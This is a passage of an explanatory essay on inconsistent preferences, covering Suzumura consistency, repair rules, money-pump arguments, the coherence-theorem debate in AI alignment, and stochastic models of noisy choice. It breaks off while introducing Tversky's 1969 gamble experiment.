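# Making inconsistent preferences consistent: what repair means and how inconsistent values are modelled

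## What makes preferences inconsistent, and what could repairing them mean?

In economics and decision theory, a preference relation records which options an agent prefers to others and which it ranks equally. The agent may be a person, committee, firm or machine. Its preferences are inconsistent when no single ranking of the options from best to worst fits all of them. The standard case is a cycle, in which the agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Most theories of rational choice assume that preferences are consistent and describe an agent by a utility function, which assigns higher numbers to more preferred options. No utility function fits a cycle, so anyone who wants to act on such an agent's preferences must either change them or work without a utility function.

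### Preference relations and utility functions

An agent weakly prefers option x to option y if x is at least as good as y. *Consistency, Choice and Rationality* (Bossert and Suzumura, 2009) derives three other relations from weak preference. The agent strictly prefers x to y if x is at least as good as y but y is not at least as good as x. The agent is indifferent if each is at least as good as the other. If neither is, the two options are not comparable, and the record has no ranking for that pair.

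A person who is indifferent between two options judges them equally good, while a person with a gap in their preferences has no judgement about how the two compare. These states are easy to confuse because a person in either one may pick at random or stay with whatever they already have.

A preference relation is complete if it has no gaps. It is transitive if, whenever x is at least as good as y and y at least as good as z, x is also at least as good as z. A relation with both properties is a consistent ordering. For a finite list of options, a consistent ordering yields a utility function at once: number the options from the bottom up and give level options the same number. (With infinitely many options this can fail. Gorno and Monteiro (2026), in *Existence of Richter-Peleg Representation for General Preferences*, go through the classic exception, in which an agent ranks the points of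 a square by their first coordinate and uses the second only to break ties. That ranking is complete and transitive, yet the real numbers do not have enough room for it.)

A cycle rules out a utility function u in three lines:

- A is preferred to B, so u(A) > u(B).
- B is preferred to C, so u(B) > u(C), and therefore u(A) > u(C).
- C is preferred to A, so u(C) > u(A), which contradicts the line before.

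The argument holds even if only one preference in the chain is strict. Suppose the agent is indifferent between A and B and between B and C, but strictly prefers C to A. Then u(A), u(B) and u(C) must all be equal, but u(C) must also be larger than u(A). So "cycle" here means a chain of preferences that returns to its start and contains at least one strict preference.

Cycles with only one strict link are probably common. Bossert and Suzumura cite the psychologist Duncan Luce's 1956 example of sugar in coffee. If each cup in a series has one more grain of sugar than the last, a drinker who cannot taste a single extra grain is indifferent between each cup and the next, but not between the first cup and one with several thousand more grains.

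Sensible procedures can also produce cycles of strict preference. Bossert and Suzumura retell the decision theorist Howard Raiffa's story of Mr Jones, who is choosing among three properties. He compares them two at a time and prefers the one that is better on more characteristics. Suppose the order from best to worst is A, B, C on cost; B, C, A on space; and C, A, B on location. A beats B on cost and location, B beats C on cost and space, and C beats A on space and location. Jones's ranking on each characteristic is consistent, but his rule for combining the rankings produces a cycle. Committees that vote on pairs of options can produce cycles in the same way.

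Some preferences appear cyclic only because different options have been given the same name. *Consistencies as meta preferences*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, describes someone who lives in Berkeley, works in San Francisco and likes to spend weekends in San Jose. The post points out that this person repeatedly pays to travel between the same three cities, and that this makes perfect sense. "San Francisco on a working morning" and "San Francisco on a Saturday" are different options, and naming them separately removes the cycle.

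The trouble is that this move always works if taken far enough. If the options are whole histories of the universe, niplav (2023) observes, any behaviour counts as maximising some utility function. So to call preferences inconsistent, one must first decide which differences between options matter. In what follows, the options are fixed, and the agent agrees that they are the same each time.

### Gaps and cycles

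A preference relation can fall short of a consistent ordering because it has gaps or because it contains a cycle, and the two problems have different remedies. Kotaro Suzumura proved in 1976 that a relation has an ordering extension if and only if it contains no cycle. Bossert, Cato and Kamaga (2023), who state the result this way in *Independent, neutral, and monotonic collective choice*, define an ordering extension as a consistent ordering that keeps every weak and every strict preference in the original relation.

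A relation has no ordering extension if it contains a cycle with a strict preference. Suppose a chain of options runs from x down to y, each at least as good as the next, but y is strictly preferred to x. An ordering extension would have to keep all of these preferences. By transitivity, the chain makes x at least as good as y, which contradicts the strict preference for y over x.

Now take a relation with no cycle. Begin by adding everything that transitivity implies: wherever a chain runs from x to y, record that x is at least as good as y. This step cannot turn a strict preference into a tie. To reduce "x above y" to a tie one would need a chain from y back to x, and that chain plus the strict preference would have been a cycle. Next, pick any pair that is still uncompared, rank it either way, add whatever follows by transitivity, and repeat until there are no gaps left. None of these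 additions can create a cycle, since a cycle through a new comparison of x over y would require a chain from y to x, and then the pair would not have been uncompared. (For infinite sets Bossert and Suzumura replace "repeat until" with Zorn's lemma, a standard tool of set theory.)

Edward Szpilrajn had proved in 1930 only that transitivity is sufficient for an extension. Bossert (2018) explains in *Suzumura-consistent relations* that Suzumura's condition is weaker than transitivity and is both necessary and sufficient, so a relation can be extended exactly when it meets the condition. Economists call such a relation "Suzumura consistent". The name can be confusing, because the relation may be incomplete and need not be transitive. For example, someone who prefers A to B and B to C, but has never compared A with C, has a Suzumura-consistent relation that is neither complete nor transitive.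 Applying transitivity would fill the gap by ranking A above C.

When a preference relation is complete, meaning that every pair of options is comparable, every failure of transitivity is a cycle. If x is at least as good as y, and y is at least as good as z, but x is not at least as good as z, then completeness implies that z is strictly preferred to x, so the preferences run from x to y to z and back to x.

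Once the comparisons that follow by transitivity are in place, there is a great deal of freedom in how to fill the remaining gaps. A corollary in *Single-crossing dominance* (2019) implies that for any pair a transitive relation leaves uncompared, there is a consistent ordering that ranks the first option above the second and another that ranks the second above the first. Kenneth Arrow had proved a stronger result in 1951, which Bossert and Suzumura reproduce. If a transitive relation compares no two options in a group, one can choose any ordering of that group and extend it and the relation to a consistent ordering of everything. For example, someone who prefers A to B and has no view about C could rank C at the top, in the middle or at the bottom without contradicting that preference.

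Completing a preference relation with gaps may be arbitrary, but it does not contradict the agent's recorded preferences. If there are finitely or countably many options and the recorded preferences contain no cycles, some function assigns each option a number in a way that respects every recorded strict preference and indifference. But Gorno and Monteiro warn that when two options get the same number, the function does not show whether the agent thought them equally good or never compared them.

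A cycle is different because at least one preference has to go, and nothing in the cycle shows which. Bossert and Suzumura make this precise. Adding comparisons can remove a cycle of strict preferences by turning any one of them into a tie. They contrast this with the smallest transitive relation that contains the cycle, which is unique. If A is preferred to B, B to C and C to A, all three options are equally good under that relation. It keeps every judgement of the form "at least as good as" but loses all the strict preferences, which were the only reason to care about the ranking.

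### A running example

Different ways of repairing a cycle give different answers, which are easier to compare using a single example. The numbers below are invented for illustration. Someone is choosing among four flats, A, B, C and D. For each pair, they say which flat they prefer and how much they would pay to swap the other for it.

| Pair | Preferred flat | Sum the person would pay to swap |
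|---|---|---|
| A and B | A | 9 |
| B and C | B | 2 |
| C and A | C | 1 |
| A and D | A | 4 |
| B and D | B | 4 |
| C and D | C | 4 |

The sum of money represents the strength of the preference, and its unit does not matter. The person has compared all six pairs, so there are no gaps, but there is one cycle: A over B, B over C, C over A. By Suzumura's result, no consistent ordering keeps all six preferences.

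Which flat ranks first depends on which preference the person drops. If they drop the preference for C over A, flat A ranks first. If they drop A over B, flat B does, and if they drop B over C, flat C does. Flat D is last in all three cases.

The sums give information that the ranking alone does not. A preference worth 9 looks harder to give up than one worth 1, though whether it should be depends on what the sums measure. The sums also introduce another inconsistency. If each sum were a difference between two utilities, A would be better than C by 9 + 2 = 11, but the person says that C is better than A by 1. A, B and C would also have equal utility, since each is better than D by 4, and this contradicts the difference of 9 between A and B. The comparisons with D therefore create a problem for fitting a utility function to the sums, though not for the ranking.

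### Repair rules

A repair rule is a procedure that takes any preference relation and returns one or more consistent orderings. This definition follows niplav's post *Resolving von Neumann-Morgenstern Inconsistent Preferences*, which represents a preference relation as a directed graph. Each option is a point, and an arrow from one point to another means that the agent prefers the first. Two opposite arrows between the same points mean indifference, and no arrow between them means a gap in the agent's preferences. For four options there are 65,536 such graphs (niplav allows arrows from a point to itself), but only 24 orderings without ties, or 75 with ties.

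The output has to be a set of orderings because the record may not determine a single one. If an agent has compared nothing, a rule has no grounds for choosing among the 24 orderings and may have to return all of them. Some procedures that economists use return a transitive relation that leaves some pairs unranked instead of a complete ordering, and "repair rule" here covers those as well.

The definition allows many rules that make no sense. For example, a procedure that always lists the flats alphabetically, whatever the person prefers, counts as a repair rule. niplav therefore compares rules by the conditions they satisfy, much as voting theorists compare electoral systems. One condition is that a rule should leave an already consistent ordering unchanged. This excludes the alphabetical rule, but not a rule that leaves consistent orderings unchanged and lists the flats alphabetically whenever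 the preferences contain a cycle.

A more useful condition, from niplav, is that every ordering a rule returns should preserve complete domination. This occurs when the options fall into two groups and the agent strictly prefers every member of one group to every member of the other. In the example, A, B and C completely dominate D. The person's inconsistent preferences among the top three flats are no reason to doubt that D is the worst, so a rule that moved D up to second place would be hard to defend.

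Conditions like these rule out some orderings but leave more than one. Here, all six orderings that put D last preserve complete domination, and flats A, B and C each come first in two of them. To choose among the six, one has to say what the repair is for.

### Four things that repair can mean

One possibility is that the person has a consistent ordering but made a mistake in reporting it, perhaps by misreading a floor plan or comparing A with C when tired. Repair then means estimating the true preference from a faulty record, and the estimate can be right or wrong because there is a fact about which flat the person prefers. niplav mentions an experiment of this kind by Jan Kirchner (2022), in which a neural network reconstructed orderings even when 10% of the comparisons were noise. The answer can be checked when the data are artificial, but usually not when they come from a person. niplav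 also cites Sören Mindermann and Stuart Armstrong (2018), who described a further obstacle, which is that any action fits equally well with a preference for that action and with a systematic bias that causes it. We therefore cannot tell from choices alone which ones were errors, and recovering a true preference requires an assumption about how people go wrong.

Repair can also mean finding the consistent ordering that changes the person's recorded answers least. This doesn't require a true preference behind the answers. If the person thinks carefully, confirms all six answers and insists that none was a slip, there is no longer a case for recovering a true preference, but we can still ask which consistent ordering is closest to the six answers. This is how niplav first framed the problem in *Turning Some Inconsistent Preferences into Consistent Ones*, an earlier draft that looks for a consistent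 preference that retains as much of the original structure as possible.

Which consistent ordering is nearest then depends on how one measures distance. If every overturned comparison counts the same, the three links of the cycle are equally good candidates to overturn. If a comparison counts in proportion to the money behind it, overturning C over A is the smallest change. The draft also raises the question of whether adding a preference is a larger change than removing one, and a reader of the draft suggested that a removal might count, say, 1.5 times as much as an addition. It is hard to see what could make 1.5 the correct figure. Such a rule can identify the nearest ordering exactly even if its measure of distance is arbitrary.

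A more cautious approach is to keep only the uncontested preferences. The preferences for A, B and C over D play no part in any cycle, so they stay. The three preferences among A, B and C contradict one another. How much counts as contested is debatable, but on a strict reading all three go, which leaves a transitive relation with gaps. Suzumura's result shows that these gaps are harmless, in the sense that one can fill them later without overturning any remaining preference. However, the person still does not know which flat to take. They have also lost a preference worth 9 along with one worth 1, and some would say that the one worth 9 should have been kept.

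These three approaches all work on the record of an agent's preferences without involving the agent. The fourth is to show the agent the cycle and let them revise their own judgements. Raiffa's story ends with Mr Jones being asked whether he would like to change his mind, after the estate agent has charged him a small premium for each swap round the circle (a money pump). Bossert and Suzumura quote a related thought from the economist Lionel Robbins, who wrote in 1935 that purposive action may well become more consistent as it becomes more conscious of itself. The first of niplav's drafts also allows for this, since it proposes telling the agent about the inconsistencies and the best ways to resolve them.

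Here a repair rule can at most propose a revision. Two people might give the same six answers about the flats and then revise them differently, one because she had forgotten how long the commute from C is, the other because he decides he cares less about space than he thought. The answers do not contain those reasons, so no procedure that uses only the answers could reproduce both revisions. A commenter on niplav's draft similarly says that resolving conflicts in human preferences should draw on people's preferences about their own preferences, and not simply on the smallest edit. But an agent may revise badly or under pressure, or may arrive at a new cycle.

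More than one of these approaches can produce the same ordering. "A, then B, then C, then D" might be an estimate of what the person wanted all along, a compromise with what they said, or what they now think. It matters which is meant, because an objection to one of these claims may not apply to the others.

### Where the question comes from

Economists came to the problem through choices. In the theory of revealed preference, which Paul Samuelson began in 1938, a consumer who buys one bundle of goods when another was affordable reveals a preference for the bundle they bought. Under Samuelson's axiom, the consumer must not also reveal the opposite preference. In 1950 Hendrik Houthakker extended this requirement to longer chains of choices to rule out cycles. For a long time, economists used the theory mainly to test whether choices fit an ordering at all. They began asking more recently what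 to infer about a person's welfare when choices fail the test, a concern that Bossert and Suzumura associate with behavioural economists such as Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel.

In AI alignment, a collection of forum posts titled *Inconsistent Values and Extrapolation* is about what it would mean to make inconsistent preferences consistent and how to model inconsistent values. The longest of niplav's posts gives several reasons for wanting an answer. A program meant to help a gambler might detect that his preferences are circular and cost him money, and its designers have to decide how it should respond. An agent's preferences may also become inconsistent when it revises the picture of the world in which they were defined. Or designers may simply want a system to behave predictably.

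niplav reports having found no academic work on the specific question. That question is a broad one, since it takes in every violation of the axioms for preferences over gambles that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s, a standard that niplav says is a choice of convenience and no endorsement. For preferences over plain options such as flats, the claim is too strong. Suzumura's theorem settles when a repair can leave every stated preference standing, and the economists who infer preferences from inconsistent choices are applying repair rules in all but name.

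## Does having cyclic preferences give an agent a reason to change them?

Breaking a cycle means giving up at least one preference, so an agent needs some reason to do it. The usual reason is that a cycle can cost the agent money.

### The money pump

Suppose the person in the running example holds flat B, and a broker offers three swaps one after another. The person considers each offer on its own and accepts if the price is no more than they said they would pay.

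| Swap | Price | Flat held afterwards | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| B for A | 9 | A | 9 |
| A for C | 1 | C | 10 |
| C for B | 2 | B | 12 |

The person is back in flat B and 12 poorer. Their preferences haven't changed, so the broker can repeat the same trades and bring the loss to 24. Lower prices would slow the loss but not stop it.

Someone whose sums came from a utility function could not lose money this way. The three swaps would be worth u(A) − u(B), u(C) − u(A) and u(B) − u(C), which add up to zero. Such a person would pay for some swaps and demand payment for others, and a full lap would bring the broker nothing. (Some economists use the money a pump could extract as a measure of how inconsistent a shopper is.)

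The argument goes back to *Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value, I* (Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes, 1955), which credits Norman Dalkey of the RAND Corporation with inspiring its example. A department head offers a Mr S three jobs: full professor at $5,000, associate professor at $5,500 or assistant professor at $6,000. Mr S prefers the higher rank when the pay differs by $500, but prefers the higher pay when it differs by $1,000. The department head charges him $25 to move from assistant to associate professor and another $25 to move from associate to full professor, then reminds him that he would rather be an assistant professor.

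Before discussing the bribes, Davidson and his co-authors give an argument that doesn't depend on anyone exploiting the agent. They propose that a choice is rational if the agent prefers no other option to the one chosen, and only then. Mr S has no such option, and neither does the person choosing a flat, who prefers C to A, A to B, and B to C. This shows that a cycle leaves the agent without a best option. It leaves the agent without a rational choice only if we accept their definition, and other rules permit a choice within a cycle.

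### An agent that sees the series coming

The person in the table treats every offer as if it were the last. A forum post, *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents*, objects that an agent could consider the whole series of offers before deciding.

Suppose the broker announces all three offers in advance. The person can then use backward induction, which means reasoning from the last offer back to the first. If they held C, they would pay 2 for B, so accepting C would leave them with B and 12 poorer. Refusing C would leave them with A and 9 poorer, which they prefer. They therefore pay 9 for A, refuse C and stop trading, so they end up with a flat they wanted at a price they were willing to pay.

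The philosopher Johan Gustafsson accepts this objection to the standard pump and builds a different one. In the version that Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, calls the Upfront Money Pump, the payment comes first. Suppose the person holds A, and the broker announces these offers:

- Pay 8 now, keep A, and there will be no more offers.
- After a refusal to pay, swap A for B at no charge.
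- After a refusal of B, swap A for C at no charge.

If offered C, the person would accept it, because they prefer C to A. When the broker offers B, they are therefore really choosing between B and C, and they would take B. So when the broker asks for 8, they are really choosing between A with 8 less and B. Since A is worth 9 more to them than B, they pay, even though they could have kept A for free by refusing everything.

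The broker could ask for anything up to 9 here. The same reasoning, with the flats rotated, gives a limit of 2 for someone who holds B and 1 for someone who holds C. Gustafsson also describes a longer series that extracts more than $1,000,000, provided that small changes in wealth don't change the agent's preferences.

Putting the payment first also deals with a known problem for backward induction: someone who has just chosen irrationally has little reason to trust their later choices. Suppose the person could receive all three offers without choosing irrationally. They would then take C at the end, so refusing B must have been irrational, which contradicts the supposition. The same reasoning, applied to the offer of B, shows that refusing to pay is irrational. The person never has to predict what they would do after a mistake.

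Gustafsson lists six premises for this argument. In plain words they are:

- The agent reasons backwards, at least about choices it could reach without an irrational choice.
- It is irrational to pay knowingly for something one could have kept for free.
- An agent that prefers X to Y would still prefer X at some price, however small.
- Whether a choice is rational depends only on what the agent can still reach, and not on offers it has already refused.
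- The series of offers is possible.
- Preferences that would force an agent into irrationality in one possible situation are irrational in every situation.

An agent might try to escape the argument by describing its options more finely. It could prefer A with 8 less to B, but prefer B to "A with 8 less, when I could have kept A for free". This is the same renaming as in the example of the three Californian cities, and without limits it would excuse any behaviour. Gustafsson therefore counts two outcomes as different only if it is rational to prefer one to the other. He discusses someone who prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, and Rome to mountaineering, but would go mountaineering if staying at home were the only alternative. Staying at home might legitimately count as a different outcome when the alternative is mountaineering, because it would then be cowardly. But he does not think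 it is rational to care, for its own sake, about having missed a free option. As he acknowledges, this is a substantive restriction on what people may want, so the argument is no longer purely formal.

### Sticking to a plan

The person holding A could decide at the start to refuse every offer, and then do so. Decision theorists call this resolute choice, and it saves the money.

Gustafsson asks what happens when the resolute person is offered C, which they prefer to A. If they refuse it anyway, they act against their all-things-considered preference. If adopting the plan has changed their preferences so that they now favour A, they have escaped the pump by giving up the cycle, which is what the argument recommended. If the plan makes them unable to accept, they are using a commitment device that was not among the original options, and the broker could make that device too expensive to use.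 They might also care about keeping to plans for its own sake. Gustafsson replies that the reasons for adopting the plan no longer apply by then, and that having adopted it is not in itself a reason to keep to it.

These replies depend heavily on the premise that refused offers do not matter, and a resolute agent rejects that premise. People often keep to plans they would now prefer to drop, and a programmer could build a system that does the same. But resolute choice has a drawback too. Whenever C is offered as part of a known pump, the person has to refuse it although they prefer it to what they have. If this happened in every setting, it would be hard to say in what sense they still preferred C to A.

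The philosopher Isaac Levi rejected the whole approach. According to Rabinowicz, in *Levi on Money Pumps and Diachronic Dutch-Book Arguments*, Levi held that practical arguments about rationality are valid only when they concern a single moment, not a series of choices. Rabinowicz disputes this. Even on Levi's view, the earlier argument about Mr S might still hold, since his cyclic preferences leave him without a best option at any one moment.

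### Missing exploiters and disputed losses

Few people meet a broker who knows their preferences and has the right three flats to offer. Gustafsson answers with his last premise, that whether someone is rational should not depend on the situation they are in. He says he is not trying to show that cycles are likely to have bad effects. The rarity of such brokers therefore doesn't undermine his conclusion about rationality, but his answer is little help to someone deciding whether sorting out their preferences is worth the time.

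Economic theory gives some reason to think the cost is often low. Laibson and Yariv (2007) show in *Safety in Markets* that competition protects consumers with non-standard preferences whom a monopolist could have exploited. Their model is about choices over time and assumes preferences that are separable between periods, so it does not directly cover a cycle among flats. But the loss is similarly limited if each flat has a single market price, because the price differences around the cycle add up to zero and a full lap costs only the moving expenses. In an earlier version of the paper, Yariv and Laibson (2004) add that when trading has costs, such losses are plausible only if people are wrong about their own future behaviour.

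A more basic objection is that the person who makes these trades has not lost anything by their own standards. They preferred A with 9 less money to B, then C with 10 less to that, then B with 12 less to that. The result counts as a loss only if we compare B with 12 less directly with B, and let this one comparison outweigh the other three. On this view, the pump only reveals a longer cycle of preferences that includes money, and one way to break the cycle would be to stop caring about money.

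The reply is that the comparison involving money is much harder to give up. B with 12 less is the same as B except that the agent has less money, which is worse. The three judgements about flats weigh rent against space and location, and any of them could be mistaken. This is a good reason to keep the preference for more money, but it depends on what the preferences are about, not on the fact that they form a cycle. The reason would also fail for someone who enjoys moving house, because they got something for their 12.

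### Is there a theorem?

Writers on AI safety have often made the stronger claim that "coherence theorems" prove an agent is liable to pursue a dominated strategy unless it chooses as if to maximize expected utility. Expected utility is the average of the possible outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities. A strategy is dominated if another available strategy is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, goes through the theorems that people cite and argues that none of them, nor any other theorem, proves this claim.

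| Theorem or argument | What it establishes | Why it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern | Preferences over lotteries (gambles with stated probabilities) fit expected utility exactly when they satisfy four axioms, including completeness and transitivity | It has no bearing on dominated strategies |
| Savage; Bolker–Jeffrey | Similar results from other sets of axioms | The same |
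| Dutch book arguments | An agent whose degrees of belief break the rules of probability will accept bets that guarantee a loss | They constrain beliefs, not preferences |
| Cox | Degrees of belief that satisfy certain axioms behave like probabilities | It also concerns only beliefs |
| Complete class | A policy avoids domination exactly when it maximises expected utility for some set of positive probabilities | It assumes complete and transitive preferences at the outset |

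Part of the disagreement is about words. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* uses "coherence theorems" for results that link avoiding some self-defeating behaviour to some consistency property. The complete class theorem fits that looser description. A critical comment on the Effective Altruism Forum copy of *There are no coherence theorems* argues, more substantively, that defeating the arguments would require a stronger case against completeness and against other ways of establishing that incoherent agents lose.

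Gustafsson's book offers money-pump arguments for most of the axioms and something close to one for the remaining axiom, continuity. Thornley responds that these arguments have debatable premises, so they are not theorems. He also points out that Gustafsson is concerned with what rationality requires, whereas the writers on AI safety are predicting what advanced systems will be like.

Thornley is right that none of the listed theorems is enough on its own. But this matters less than it may seem in the flats example, because he mainly disputes the axiom of completeness, and the person has compared every pair of flats. Completeness is also not one of the six premises in Gustafsson's argument against cycles of strict preference.

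It is less clear whether an agent has a reason to change cyclic preferences when the cycle includes indifference. Someone who cannot taste one extra grain of sugar may swap each cup for one with a grain more, but no preference requires them to. Davidson and colleagues argue that such a person would accept each swap in turn, being indifferent to it, and end up with a cup they think is worse than the first. To show that these preferences are irrational, Gustafsson has to assume completeness and a further principle of caution.

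### Does the argument also rule out gaps?

Thornley gives a test for distinguishing a gap in someone's preferences from indifference. Someone is choosing between a Fabergé egg and their long-lost wedding album, and prefers neither. If they were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make them prefer it to the album. If they still prefer neither, they have a gap.

Suppose this person owns the egg. A dealer offers to swap it for the album, and then to swap the album and a dollar for the egg. The person has no preference against either swap, so they might make both and lose a dollar, but nothing requires them to. According to *Absolutist AI* (2023), agents with incomplete preferences may pursue dominated strategies, but no one can show that they must. niplav notes that an agent that picks at random when it cannot compare two options will lose on average. If the egg's owner flips a coin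 at each offer, they will lose a dollar one time in four.

Thornley's remedy is never to choose anything strictly worse than an option already turned down. The owner who has given up the egg for the album then refuses the egg less a dollar. If the agent's strict preferences are transitive and it can foresee the offers, this policy never makes it act against a preference. To do so, the agent would have to reject an option because it was worse than something it had already refused, and take an even worse one instead. By transitivity, both would be worse than the refused option, and an agent with foresight would not have gone on to a choice between them. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) reports that Petersen turned this reply into a formal choice rule in 2023, and concludes that rational agents need not be expected utility maximisers.

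Gustafsson has a series of offers meant to force the owner to pay for something they already own. The dealer offers, in order, the egg less a dollar, the egg less two dollars, the album, and the album less a dollar. Each refusal leads to the next offer, and the owner cannot compare the egg with the album even after these deductions. At the last offer, they might keep the egg or take the album less a dollar. A cautious owner would therefore take the full album when offered it, to avoid ending up with the album less a dollar. Knowing this, they might still accept the egg less two dollars when offered it. To avoid that outcome, a cautious owner would take the first offer and pay a dollar for an egg they already owned.

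Thornley's policy also works for this series of offers. Someone who has refused the album will not then take the album less a dollar, so they can safely refuse everything and keep the egg. Gustafsson would again answer that refused offers can't matter, because the album is no longer available by then and having refused it is no reason to do anything.

An agent with preference gaps can follow a rule of refusing anything worse than an option they have already turned down, without acting against any preference, but an agent with cyclic preferences cannot. In the Upfront Money Pump, an agent who holds A and has refused B would also have to refuse C, because they prefer B to C. That would leave them with A, even though they prefer C to A. So the money pump is a much better argument against cycles than against gaps.

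### Will AI systems become consistent by themselves?

Even if rationality requires consistent preferences, an AI system might not have them. Writers who expect advanced systems to become consistent cite pressures from design, competition and self-modification.

One argument that designed agents will lose their cyclic preferences is that developers will fix faults that waste money or time. If a delivery program kept sending vans in circles, someone would correct it. This is plausible for cycles that show up in testing or use, but it gives developers no reason to look for cycles that never waste anything. Measurements can show whether larger language models are more consistent, but not whether developers fixing wasteful faults made them so.

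According to the argument from competition, exploitable agents lose their resources to others and disappear. There is some economic theory on this, and most of it counts against the argument. Laibson and Yariv find that markets protect traders with the inconsistent preferences they study, so markets would not drive those traders out. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* also cites von Widekind (2008) on how preferences that violate expected utility can be evolutionarily stable. Neither result is specifically about cyclic preferences.

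The most elaborate argument that an agent would remove its cycles concerns self-modification. In a 2007 paper on self-improving AI, Stephen Omohundro claimed that one could derive expected utility from an agent's lack of vulnerabilities. On his view, a system able to change itself will notice where it could lose and remove the weakness. Thornley finds two errors in the derivation. Omohundro overlooks completeness, treating a relation without cycles as a full ordering, and he leaves out the continuity axiom. A system that had removed all its cycles could therefore still have gaps in its preferences. *Absolutist AI*, which defends training systems to obey certain constraints absolutely, adds that the argument presupposes a training reward that depends only on the value of outcomes. The argument is based on reasoning about what a capable agent would want, not on observed cases.

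Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, defends the more modest view that such arguments identify a force on advanced systems. Other forces can outweigh it, so identifying it isn't enough to predict behaviour. Harris, summarising a paper by the philosopher Adam Bales, lists three claims that would together be enough, all of which Bales rejects: AI will avoid exploitation, avoiding exploitation means maximising expected utility, and we can predict what expected utility maximisers do.

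### Which preference should change?

An agent that accepts it should get rid of its cycle has many ways to do so. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* points out that three pizza toppings have at least six consistent orderings, any of which would stop the agent from paying to go in circles. For the four flats, any of the 24 orderings without ties would work, including those that put D first. Overturning the preference worth 9 stops the money pump just as well as overturning the one worth 1.

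The person also cannot choose a repair by asking which one they prefer. Each of the three ways to break the cycle puts a different flat first, so if they judge the repairs by the flat they lead to, their preferences among the repairs form the same cycle. The money pump gives them a reason to drop one of the three preferences, but no reason to drop any particular one.

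## Do people really have cyclic preferences, or only noisy ones?

A person who once chooses A over B, B over C and C over A may not have cyclic preferences. People often choose differently when they face the same pair of options again, and someone with a consistent ordering who sometimes picks the option they rank lower will occasionally produce a cycle by accident.

Suppose a person ranks flats A, B and C in that order. They choose A over B two times in three, B over C two times in three, and A over C four times in five. If they answer each question once and their errors are independent, the chance of the cycle "A over B, B over C, C over A" is 2/3 × 2/3 × 1/5, or 4/45. The chance of the opposite cycle is 1/3 × 1/3 × 4/5, which is also 4/45. So about 18% of such people would look cyclic. If they tossed a coin for every answer, the figure would be 25%.

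To distinguish cyclic preferences from errors, researchers ask the same questions many times and measure how often people choose each option. They also need a model of how errors can change those percentages.

### Models of noisy choice

In an independent-noise model, each option x has one fixed value u(x). Each time a person chooses, a random error shifts the apparent value of each option, and they take whichever looks better. The errors are independent and come from the same distribution.

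Louis Thurstone proposed a model of this kind in 1927, with normally distributed errors. In its simplest form, the probability of choosing x over y is

p(x,y) = Φ((u(x) − u(y)) / (σ√2)),

where σ is the standard deviation of each error and Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The Bradley–Terry model, from 1952, gives

p(x,y) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(u(x) − u(y)))).

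This formula follows if the errors have a Gumbel distribution, which is slightly skewed. In both models, the probability is 50% when the two values are equal and rises towards 100% as x gets better. The three flats above fit Bradley–Terry with values of 1.39 for A, 0.69 for B and 0 for C. (Estimating such values from real choices is a separate problem.)

In a mixture of orderings, by contrast, the person has several consistent orderings. Each choice follows one of them, drawn at random, without error.

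The term "random utility" is confusing here because some authors use it only for independent noise and others include mixtures. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses "general random utility model" for a mixture. *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani, 2024) allows errors to be correlated across options, which makes its basic random utility model equivalent to a mixture.

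### Three tests

Each test below is a condition on the choice probabilities for every three options x, y and z.

| Test | Condition | Models that always pass |
|---|---|---|
| Strong stochastic transitivity | If p(x,y) and p(y,z) are both at least 1/2, then p(x,z) is at least as large as the larger of them | Independent noise |
| Weak stochastic transitivity | If p(x,y) and p(y,z) are both at least 1/2, then p(x,z) is at least 1/2 | Independent noise; one fixed ordering with an error rate below 1/2 on every pair |
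| Triangle inequality | p(x,y) + p(y,z) + p(z,x) is at most 2 | Independent noise; any mixture of orderings |

Independent noise passes the strong test because a larger gap in value between two options means a higher probability of choosing the better one. If x is at least as good as y, and y is at least as good as z, the gap between x and z is at least as large as either of the other gaps.

The triangle inequality holds for mixtures because each ordering agrees with at most two of the three comparisons x above y, y above z and z above x, so their probabilities can't add up to more than 2. A mixture can still fail the weak test. For example, drawing equally often from the orderings ABC, BCA and CAB gives three probabilities of 2/3 around the cycle, for a total of exactly 2.

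Anyone who passes the strong test also passes the other two, but Wasson and colleagues show that neither the weak test nor the triangle inequality implies the other. Someone who always chooses x over y and y over z, but chooses x over z only half the time, passes the weak test but fails the triangle inequality, with a total of 2.5. Someone who chooses x over y and y over z 60% of the time, but x over z only 40% of the time, fails the weak test but satisfies the triangle inequality, with a total of 1.8. With three options, three-quarters of possible sets of probabilities pass the weak test and two-thirds satisfy the triangle inequality in both directions round the cycle, so the triangle inequality is slightly harder to satisfy by chance.

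Suppose someone chooses A over B 90% of the time, B over C 60% of the time, and C over A 60% of the time. Their majority choices form a cycle, so they fail the weak test and therefore the strong one. The three probabilities add up to 2.1, which is above the limit of 2, so they fail the triangle inequality as well. If these are the true probabilities and not just estimates, neither independent noise nor any mixture of orderings can explain them.

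Combining a mixture with ordinary mistakes doesn't explain these probabilities either. If the person makes mistakes less than half the time on each pair, whichever option they prefer at that moment, the mistakes pull every probability towards 50%. Without mistakes, the probabilities would be at least 90%, 60% and 60%, so their total would still be above 2.

The remaining explanation is that error rates differ from pair to pair. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues give the example of a person with the fixed ordering x, y, z who makes mistakes 5% of the time on the neighbouring pairs but 25% of the time on x and z. The total is 0.95 + 0.95 + 0.25 = 2.15, although this person has no cycle, so a total above 2 does not prove that preferences are cyclic. In the flats example, however, the majority choices also form a cycle, so a fixed ordering would need an error rate above one half on at least one pair.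 A person with the ordering A, B, C, for example, would have to choose C over A by mistake 60% of the time.

### Tversky's gambles

The best-known evidence for cyclic preferences comes from an experiment that the psychologist Amos Tversky published in 1969. As Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober describe in *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011), Tversky screened 18 volunteers and kept the eight who seemed most prone to cycles. These eight were shown five gambles two at a time, and they faced each of the ten pairs 20 times with other questions in between. They had to pick one gamble each time, even if they were indifferent.

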